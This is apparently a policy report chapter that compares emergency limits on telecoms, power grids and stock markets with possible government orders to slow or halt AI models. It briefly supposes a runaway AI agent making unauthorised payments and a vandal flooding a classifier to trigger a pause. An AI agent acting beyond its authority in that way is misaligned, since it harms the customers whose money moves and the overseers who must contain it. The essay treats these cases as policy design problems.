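On 5 August 2019 India's government cut phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. The *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*, issued by the Department of Telecommunications, allowed the top home affairs official of the central or a state government to order such suspensions. In January 2020 the Supreme Court told the authorities to review the restrictions, and mobile internet began to return in stages. The table draws on the list of orders in the Supreme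 Court of India's *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), and two of the site counts come from press and research reports.

| Order of | Mobile internet | Websites allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2020 | 2G for contract customers in five districts | An approved list |
| 24 January | 2G in all districts, including verified prepaid customers | 301 |
| 7 February | 2G | 481 |
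| 15 February | 2G | 1,485 |
| 24 February | 2G | 1,674 |
| 4 March | 2G | All |

2G is a mobile standard from the 1990s. A 2-megabyte web page takes 160 seconds to load at 100 kilobits a second, a plausible 2G speed, and less than two seconds at 10 megabits a second on a 4G connection.

"2G only" was a clever wording for an order to slow mobile internet, because a phone company can comply by turning off its newer networks and anyone with a phone can see the result on the screen. An order to "halve the speed" would have left unclear which speed to halve. The nearest equivalent for AI is an order to run only a named older model, although outsiders find it much harder to tell one release from the next than to tell 2G from 4G.

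Lakshané and Waghre (2020), in *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, tested the 301 entries on the list of approved websites and found only 126 usable to any degree. A typical page on a phone makes about 70 requests, many of them to servers with other names, which were blocked because they were not on the list. One large bank's home page was on the list, but the address where customers logged in was not. None of the four email services worked, for the same reason. The government made internet providers responsible for blocking everything not on the list without telling them how to interpret vague entries such as "Gov.in".

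A list of approved tools or customers for an AI model could fail in the same way. An agent that books a patient's appointment may use a calendar, a login service and a messaging system, and it stops working if officials forget to list one of them. Officials should test such a list on real tasks before it takes effect.

Some users got around the restrictions. Scroll's *J&K* reported that, according to the authorities, people were reaching banned social media sites through VPNs.

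It is unclear whether slow internet reduced violence. The government told the court that about 108 terrorist incidents between August 2019 and April 2020 justified keeping the 2G limit. The petitioners said that terrorism had declined since the internet came to the region. Neither argument separates the effect of the 2G limit from other influences. The incidents all happened while restrictions were in force, so a critic could cite them as evidence that the restrictions had failed.

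The petitioners gathered testimony from doctors, teachers, lawyers and business people about the harm caused by the 2G limit, and pointed out that students could not follow video lessons during the pandemic lockdown. Firstpost's *Kashmir fumes as crawling 2G internet hits businesses, academics* described continuing damage to hotel bookings and online shops. The government answered that fixed lines had no speed limit by then, that health workers had used them to get medical guidance, and that lessons were available on television and radio. Those substitutes presumably helped some people, though pamphlets could not replace video calls with doctors.

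The court declined to restore 4G, but it criticised the authorities for restricting the whole territory without explaining why every district needed restrictions. It sent the question to a committee of three senior officials. In August 2020 the authorities restored fast mobile internet in two districts as a trial. NDTV reported that the order of January 2021 still exempted only those two. Such a trial is a good way to lift a restriction, because officials can compare the places where they have relaxed it with the rest. A government could likewise lift a cap on an AI model for one group of customers first.

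4G returned across Jammu and Kashmir on 5 February 2021, after 550 days. The Internet Society counts 213 of those days as having no internet at all, which seems to include the weeks when people could reach only approved sites. Article 14's *140 Changing Reasons For J&K’s High-Speed Internet Ban* (2021) found that the territory's government had issued more than 140 orders from January 2020 on, citing reasons from cross-border infiltration to election safety.

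India has since tightened its procedure. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* require officials to publish each order with its reasons, name the area and type of service, and limit the order to 15 days. Officials must first consider whether any other reasonable means would work. Every telecoms company appoints a "nodal officer" in each area to receive orders. A committee of senior officials reviews each order within five days and may cancel it.

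These rules are better in several ways than the American AI bill, which sets no expiry date for orders and lets the official who issued an order decide the first petition against it. But the 15-day limit does not stop renewals, so officials could have covered Kashmir's 550 days of restrictions with 37 consecutive orders. Only government officials sit on the committee, and it need not publish its findings, a weakness that PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* noted in the draft.

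### Egypt in 2011 and Iran in 2026

Egypt's government ordered internet providers to shut down on 27 January 2011, two days after mass protests began. The providers withdrew their routes, the announcements that show other networks how to reach their addresses. Without these routes, other networks could not direct traffic to them. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed the event from routing records. About 2,500 of the 2,928 visible blocks of Egyptian addresses disappeared within 20 minutes. When the government relented five and a half days later, most of the blocks returned within half an hour.

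The cut was quick because few parties had to act. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, notes in its summary of the study that the country's undersea cables all connected through one building, which the state telecoms company controlled. The government also protected some customers at first, keeping blocks that served the stock exchange and two national banks online until the evening of 31 January. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at about $90 million.

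Iran used a different method in January 2026, also during protests. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that international traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC on 8 January and had almost ceased by 18:45. Most of Iran's routes stayed in place, but the state company that runs the main international gateway discarded the traffic there, so the government did not need each provider's cooperation. In the first phase the authorities also cut domestic services, and landline calls worked only intermittently.

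A longer shutdown followed during American and Israeli military operations. It lasted 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026).

Such orders are becoming more common. Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions* cites the campaign group Access Now, which counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Deliberately forgotten*, warn that shutdowns with no end date are also increasing each year.

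### How outsiders measure a cut

Researchers outside a country mainly use three kinds of evidence:

- Routing records list the blocks of addresses that networks say they can reach.
- Active probes are small messages sent to addresses in the country, to see which ones reply. The IODA project at Georgia Tech probes 4.2 million blocks worldwide at least once every ten minutes.
- Traffic records come from companies such as Cloudflare, which carry a large share of the world's web traffic. "Telescopes" add to them by listening on unused addresses for stray messages.

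Routing records were enough to detect the shutdown in Egypt, but they would not have revealed the one in Iran, because the gateway discarded traffic while 80 to 88% of the country's address blocks remained listed in them. During the second shutdown, 96.9% of the blocks that Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed did not reply.

Internet scans erred in the other direction, by counting too many machines. After each shutdown, a widely used scanning service counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of them did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was sending empty replies for addresses that had no machine. The count for neighbouring Turkey, which they used as a comparison, showed no such jump.

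The end date of the January shutdown depends on how a shutdown is defined. Aceto and colleagues put it at the 18th, when a little traffic briefly came back, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka put it at the 25th. In the following weeks, users could reach only approved services, and traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level.

Slowing a network is much harder to detect than shutting it down. For more than a week before the January cut, Iranians reported local slowdowns and apps that would not load, but these problems barely showed in national totals. Aceto and colleagues later found a sign of the slowdown in Cloudflare's data. Traffic that looked human had dropped to about 35% of its peak by 4 January, while the share from automated programs had risen, because programs keep trying on a slow connection after people give up.

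Someone checking compliance with an order to slow or halt an AI service can be misled in similar ways. A model can remain on a provider's price list after its servers have stopped responding. If throttling drives away people but not automated programs, total traffic will understate the effect on ordinary users.

### Which calls go first

Networks are often overloaded in an emergency even when nobody has restricted them, so priority calling lets essential users through. In the United States, an approved official dials a special code before the number or, on a landline, enters a personal PIN. The call then gets the next free channel, ahead of other waiting calls, but traditionally does not cut off a call already in progress. CISA's *OEC TSP Operations Guide* (2016) describes a companion system for circuits, in which the government assigns priority levels in advance so that companies know which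 lines to install or repair first.

Britain's harsher scheme, MTPAS, lets police ask mobile networks to reserve busy masts for phones with special SIM cards. The Conversation's *How the London bombings showed the need for tomorrow's mobile tech* (2015) describes it as a fallback for the emergency services. Police used its predecessor around Aldgate station after the 2005 bombings, and the network involved estimated that hundreds of thousands of calls by the public failed.

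Both schemes depend on officials issuing the codes or SIM cards before the emergency. American priority codes also work across many phone companies, while an AI company's list of important customers applies only to its own service. If a government issued hospitals and emergency services with a priority credential that every large AI provider accepted, a hospital could switch providers during an emergency without losing priority.

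### How load shedding works

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The grid's frequency, the number of cycles the current completes each second, shows whether they match. In North America it should be 60 hertz. If customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can bring down the entire grid.

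Load shedding cuts off some customers so that the rest keep their power. The grid operator decides how many megawatts to cut and divides the total among the local utilities. Each utility chooses which circuits to switch off, and ideally rotates them so that nobody goes without power for long. Automatic relays also disconnect customers without an order if the grid's frequency drops below a set level.

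When utilities cut power, they try to spare circuits that serve hospitals and other critical sites. The British government can order planned cuts under the Energy Act 1976. Britain's emergency plan sorts customers into lettered blocks that lose power for three hours at a time, and sites that want protection must apply beforehand. In the United States, reliability standards require grid operators to keep emergency plans and train their staff in them.

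### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021 extreme cold in Texas increased demand for heating and disabled power plants of every kind. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered a first cut of 1,000 megawatts in supply to customers at about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. Plants kept failing, and the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, where many plants could have disconnected after nine minutes. At its lowest it was barely above 59.3 hertz, the level at which automatic relays would have begun disconnecting customers. ERCOT's further orders brought the frequency back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The grid had been less than five minutes from a possible collapse, and restarting it could have taken weeks.

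ERCOT's orders to cut power totaled 10,500 megawatts within an hour of the first order. The total peaked at 20,000 megawatts, about a quarter of what Texans would otherwise have used. The cuts lasted nearly three days, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power at some point.

The utilities could not keep rotating the outages because too few circuits were left after they set aside those serving hospitals and other critical sites and those needed for the automatic relays. Some neighbourhoods stayed dark for days while others never lost power. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold.

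Some of the cuts also made the shortage worse. Texas generates much of its electricity from natural gas, and the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply the gas need electricity themselves. Most of these sites were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. When they lost power, gas production fell and some power plants ran short of fuel. A joint report by the federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC attributed 21.5% of the decline in gas production to power losses at gas facilities, though it could not separate deliberate cuts from storm damage to power lines. Researchers at the University of Texas found that 67 sites in the fuel supply chain had joined a programme that paid them to switch off in an emergency.

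Nobody meant to cut off the gas supply, but the operators of many gas sites had never filled in the form that would have protected those sites. Texas later passed laws requiring officials to map the gas supply chain and identify its critical sites.

An order against an AI model could cause the same kind of damage by locking out some of the company's own engineers, as the June 2026 order did, or a security contractor that uses the model to protect the company's servers. Exemptions should therefore cover anyone needed to end the emergency, as well as customers with an obvious claim, such as hospitals.

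### A Texas law for very large users

Data centres have since become some of the largest customers on the Texas grid. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to sites that can draw 75 megawatts or more. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely during load shedding, with exceptions for critical industrial and gas facilities. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell large users with backup generators to run them or reduce demand. A separate voluntary programme pays large users to cut their consumption at a day's notice.

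The law would not cover the example service, which draws 12.5 megawatts before cooling, about a sixth of the threshold. Data centres that connected before 2026 are also exempt from the remote-disconnection duty, so that duty will matter more as new sites open.

So far officials have applied the law mainly by writing rules. In 2025 the Public Utility Commission of Texas began separate proceedings on connection standards, demand forecasts, sites co-located with power plants, and the voluntary programme. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Energy Secretary used a separate federal power to let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. Texas avoided load shedding, so the storm did not test the new disconnection duty.

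AI clusters have cut their power use within a minute in voluntary trials, so rapid cuts look technically feasible. But a site can comply by switching to its own generators and keep running its AI service at the same level, so the law is no substitute for an order that applies to the model itself.

### How far the comparison holds

| Case | Legal power | What operators did | Speed | Proof | Harm |
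|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York tunnels, 2005 | No agreed procedure | Cut power to transmitters | No public record | Phones lost signal | No mobile calls, even to emergency services |
| Kashmir, 2020–21 | National suspension rules | Limited mobile data to 2G | Eased in stages over a year | Visible on any phone | Lost schooling, trade and medical contact |
| Egypt, 2011 | Order to providers | Withdrew routes | About 20 minutes | Routing records | About $90 million |
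| Iran, January 2026 | State control of the gateway | Discarded traffic | Just over two hours | Probes and traffic records | Even domestic calls unreliable |
| Texas, 2021 | Grid operator's instruction | Switched off circuits | 10,500 megawatts within an hour | Frequency and metered demand | Days without heat, deaths |

Much of the utilities' procedure would transfer to AI, including rotating outages. If the example service were limited to 2.5 million tokens a second, refusing requests at random would ruin almost every long agent task. The company could instead sort its customers into eight groups of equal demand and switch off three at a time. The other five would use exactly 2.5 million tokens a second at the peak, and all their requests would get through. Each customer would lose four and a half hours of a twelve-hour peak, on a timetable published in advance, so it could tell its agents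 to finish or save their work beforehand.

Rotation has drawbacks that utilities know well. When power returns to a neighbourhood, all the heaters start at once and demand jumps above its usual level. AI customers would similarly save up work for their turn, so the company would still need to limit each group's use. Exempting some customers also means deeper cuts for everyone else, as happened in Texas. If a tenth of the example service's peak demand is exempt, the other customers must give up about 42% of theirs. If half is exempt, they must give up 75%, which leaves each group with only a brief period of service each day.

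The comparison is weakest on how much to cut. ERCOT knew within minutes that cutting 10,500 megawatts had been enough to stop the fall in grid frequency, because the frequency recovered, and anyone with a meter could have confirmed this at a wall socket. Officials can use tokens per second to measure how much a model is writing, but not how much danger remains. Counting cyberattacks comes closer to measuring the danger, but victims may discover an attack weeks later and never learn which model helped. If attacks fell by a tenth after a government halved one model's output, nobody could be sure that the order was the cause.

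For some incidents, officials could use a simple count to judge whether an order had worked. If agents on a company's platform were making unauthorised payments, officials could count the payments each hour, and a fall to zero would be fairly good evidence of compliance. For a model with a dangerous skill, officials would have to rely instead on how long experts need to get past its filter, which takes days to measure.

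Without such a number, officials also can't set an automatic trigger like the grid's relays or the circuit breakers on stock exchanges. For most AI dangers, though, they have more than the nine minutes ERCOT had, and a cap that is off by a tenth will not make every other model fail. They can therefore start with a mild restriction and tighten it, unless an attack is already under way.

The lack of a measure also matters when deciding when an order should end. ERCOT restored power to customers as generation caught up with demand, whereas the end of the June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on negotiation.

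## Trading halts and emergency orders on exchanges

Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because they have a public number to watch and a rule that sets in advance what happens when it falls too far. Officials dealing with most AI dangers have no equivalent number or rule. Exchanges also have decades of records of how traders behave when a halt is near.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

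In the United States, a circuit breaker stops all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls too far below its previous close.

| Fall from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

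The thresholds and the length of each halt are public. On Friday 20 November 2026, during a sell-off in AI shares, the index closed at 6,918.45 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). Anyone could have calculated over the weekend that falls to about 6,434, 6,019 and 5,535 points would trigger halts in the next session. Traders also knew how long each halt would last, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic applied "until further notice".

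The exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), describes how a halt works. A central data processor checks the index every second. When the index passes a threshold, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each one halts the shares it lists. After 15 minutes, they hold auctions to find reopening prices.

The US market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on only one day before 2020, in October 1997. They stopped it on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

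| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The circuit breaker measures a single day's fall, so a slow slide doesn't trigger it. By 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its October record, but it closed only 3.59% down that day. A rule that halts an AI service after a sudden jump in misuse would likewise miss a gradual increase.

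Fixed numbers also go out of date. The first US circuit breakers, in 1988, were triggered by falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19%. By October 1997 the lower trigger had been raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A cap on AI use written as a fixed number of tokens would probably become outdated much faster.

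### Price bands on single shares

A separate system, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), restricts the price of each share. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25, normally the average price over the past five minutes. A 5% band lets it trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, trading in that share pauses for five minutes unless buyers take the shares on offer at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds. The band for most smaller companies is 10%.

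In 2025, shares reached the edge of a price band in this way 97,195 times. Trading paused in only 10,763 of those cases, and the other 89% ended within 15 seconds. An AI company could use a similar two-step rule for accounts. If an account's use suddenly jumped, the software could hold it at its earlier rate for a few minutes, then suspend it only if the account kept trying to exceed that rate. Most honest customers would then never need to ask a person to restore their access.

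Exchanges are now extending the bands to overnight trading and plan to start on 6 December 2026. The US share market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approved the change in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The overnight bands will generally be 20% wide, and the exchanges will publish them before each session. Trading will not pause automatically, but the exchange that lists a share may halt trading in it for the rest of the night. The exchanges must report on how this works and then propose permanent rules. Introducing an AI threshold in the same way seems sensible, because nobody knows the right number yet.

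### Do halts calm markets?

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the March 2020 halts calmed the market without doing harm. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon moved about as much from second to second as on other turbulent days that spring. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that the World Federation of Exchanges also judged the halts effective after studying detailed records of trades and quotes around them.

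Exchanges run these halts, so neither group is neutral. The evidence also doesn't show how prices would have moved on those days without a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, when prices usually move most, so prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors know that trading will stop at a certain price. Investors who may soon be unable to sell have a reason to sell early. As the price nears the threshold, price swings and trading increase sharply, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The model also shows that a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices, according to an account from MIT's Sloan business school. Chen and colleagues found support for the model's predictions in market data.

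### China's breaker of January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% the market closed for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the open. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the second time, the index reached 7% one minute after the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

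The thresholds were too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. The thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American levels, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry.

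Researchers have since looked for signs of such a rush. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts on the two January days delayed the market's adjustment to new prices and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of Chinese shares that hit their individual daily price ceilings during the market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the index came within about 3% of the breaker. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker does not explain the whole fall.

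The United States had a milder version of the same problem on 27 October 1997. The first halt lasted half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group thinks the low, closely spaced thresholds may have added to the selling.

However, the group found no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then recovered before reaching the first threshold of 7%. On the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed but never reached the second threshold of 13%. In 2016 an advisory panel had cited China in recommending that the first threshold be raised from 7% to around 10%. After March 2020, the only person who served on both the panel and the group no longer saw a need for this change.

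That is a weak test, because on 16 March the index fell past 7% in a second, which left no time for a rush, and on two other days it took only a few minutes. The falls after reopening provide some evidence about the 13% threshold but little about the approach to 7%. The evidence for a rush is fairly strong when thresholds are low and close together, but much less clear for the current American ones.

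South Korea's circuit breaker for the KOSPI index stops trading for 20 minutes after falls of 8% and 15%, and for the rest of the day at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the halt on 6 November was the tenth that year.

Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which pauses only computer-driven program trading for five minutes after a 5% move in a futures price. It resembles an order that pauses AI agents but lets people continue to ask questions. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, reported that it had operated 49 times on the main market in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, and cited experts who consider the 2001 rule outdated. Officials observed that shares often kept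 falling until the full breaker stopped trading, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*. The pauses may still have slowed some of the falls, but five minutes seems too short to change investors' minds about a real shock.

### The 2008 ban on short selling

Regulators can also act on their own judgement. In an emergency, the SEC can issue an order suspending or changing trading rules for up to ten business days, and it can extend the order to 30 calendar days in total.

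In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC used its emergency power to ban most short sales of nearly 1,000 financial stocks for about three weeks. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and the SEC feared that they were driving down bank shares.

In *Shackling Short Sellers*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013) compared stocks covered by the short-selling ban with similar stocks that were not. Short selling of large companies' shares fell by about 77%, but prices appeared unaffected. Trading conditions became much worse for all but the smallest quarter of the companies covered by the ban. In their 2010 draft, they found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, individual trades moved prices more, and prices swung more within the day. Ordinary investors therefore paid more to trade.

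The short-selling ban's effect on prices was the hardest to judge. Boehmer and colleagues found in a 2010 draft that the stocks covered by the ban rose sharply at first, but the government had announced a large bank rescue the same day. Stocks added to the list later did not rise, which suggests that the rescue, rather than the ban, raised the prices of the original stocks.

The SEC could see that short selling had fallen, but it could learn little from this about whether the ban had helped the banks. An order could likewise halve an AI model's output without reducing attacks. The ban also removed traders who had been making the market work better. A ban on all security work with an AI model would similarly stop people from using it to find and repair flaws.

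### Knight Capital and the broker's own switch

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later found that a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. On that server, a setting that the new software used started a program Knight had abandoned years before. The program kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests, and turned 212 requests into more than 4 million trades.

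The wider market hardly moved that morning, so the market-wide breaker did not trigger. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers because they thought it was causing the problem, and this started the old program on those servers too. An AI company that rolls back a model in a hurry could make a similar mistake.

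A 2010 SEC rule already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order automatically and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control" and cannot leave them to its customers. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that ended up holding the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million.

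Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, too fast for the government to order a halt in time. A runaway AI agent with access to payments could also do most of its damage before an official heard about it. As under the broker rule, a limit could apply where instructions enter the system. The bank or software platform that receives the agent's payment instructions could refuse, for example, more than 20 payments an hour from one agent. The model's developer is less well placed to do this because it usually cannot see the customer's accounts.

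### Cancelling trades after May 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes. Market-wide trading halts then began only at a 10% fall, so trading continued. Some shares traded at one cent. Near the low point, an automatic pause stopped trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards.

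That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the fall. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds. A person who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. Traders who had bought at a very low price and resold at a normal one could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, which left them owing shares they no longer had. Regulators later found that uncertainty about cancellations made firms less willing to trade during such a crisis.

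The exchanges adopted clearer thresholds later that year. When Knight's orders distorted prices in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%, so Knight had to bear most of its losses.

Exchanges can cancel a trade because it is an entry in shared records. In 2010, the shares and money changed hands only three days after the trade. An AI company cannot take back instructions for an attack once someone has read them. Actions by AI agents fall between these two cases. An order could require the company to delay payments, file deletions and similar actions by an hour so that it could still cancel them. This would slow every agent's work, so it makes more sense for large payments and permanent deletions than for restaurant bookings.

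### Would an automatic halt work for AI?

Automatic halts are tolerable on exchanges partly because they are short, so a false alarm stops trading for only 15 minutes. A 15-minute halt at peak would delay 4.5 million of the example service's answers, compared with 324 million for a full-day halt. A government could therefore let software briefly pause new agent tasks and leave any longer restriction to officials. Even a brief automatic pause needs a reasonable trigger, and most of the triggers in the AI bills require somebody to judge what a model did.

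A trigger based on the number of harmful requests would be easy to abuse. If the model paused whenever its classifier flagged 10,000 requests in an hour, one account with Anthropic's lowest limit of 4,000 requests a minute could trigger a pause in two and a half minutes, so a vandal could repeatedly shut the service for everyone. Counting suspicious accounts instead of requests would help, but an attacker can open many accounts. Triggering a stock market halt by moving an index of 500 large companies by 7% costs far more.

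American share trading is also spread across many exchanges. The 17 covered by the price-band plan can stop together because they follow the same rules and receive the same messages. During the March 2020 halts, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time. CME, the main American futures exchange, was outside that message system and halted trading manually after learning of the halts on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began.

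AI companies could build a similar message system without merging their services. They would need an agreed signal, a contact who is always on duty and regular drills, like the circuit breaker tests that the exchanges' data processors run four times a year. But users could still switch to foreign services or open-weight models, whereas a halted share reopens on one main market.

### Would an announced AI limit cause a rush?

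No AI service has had a public threshold like those on exchanges, so the size of any rush is unknown. Most users would probably have less reason to rush than sellers do. A trader who sells late gets a lower price because others have sold first, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses nothing when others do the same, provided the service has enough capacity.

Some users would still hurry to get answers before a stop, because the answers remain useful afterwards. A company with a large report due would run it early, and a rival training its own model on the answers would collect as many as it could. If the government announced a full stop 24 hours ahead, the example service could use its spare capacity to produce 216 million extra answers, raising that day's output by two thirds. Chip capacity limits the rush, and the operator could limit it further by holding each account to its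 usual rate after the announcement.

A government worried about dangerous answers should therefore give little notice of a stop. It could still publish the rules in advance, including how long a first pause lasts and who can extend it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that tying a halt to price volatility rather than a particular price reduces the magnet effect. An AI trigger could similarly depend on something users cannot easily watch, such as the number of confirmed unauthorised payments across several companies.

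Keeping the exact threshold secret would make a rush even harder, but officials could then change it to suit themselves. To avoid suspicion, they could add random characters to the threshold and publish a hash of the result before the rule takes effect. After a halt, they would reveal the threshold and the characters so that anyone could check that the threshold had not changed.
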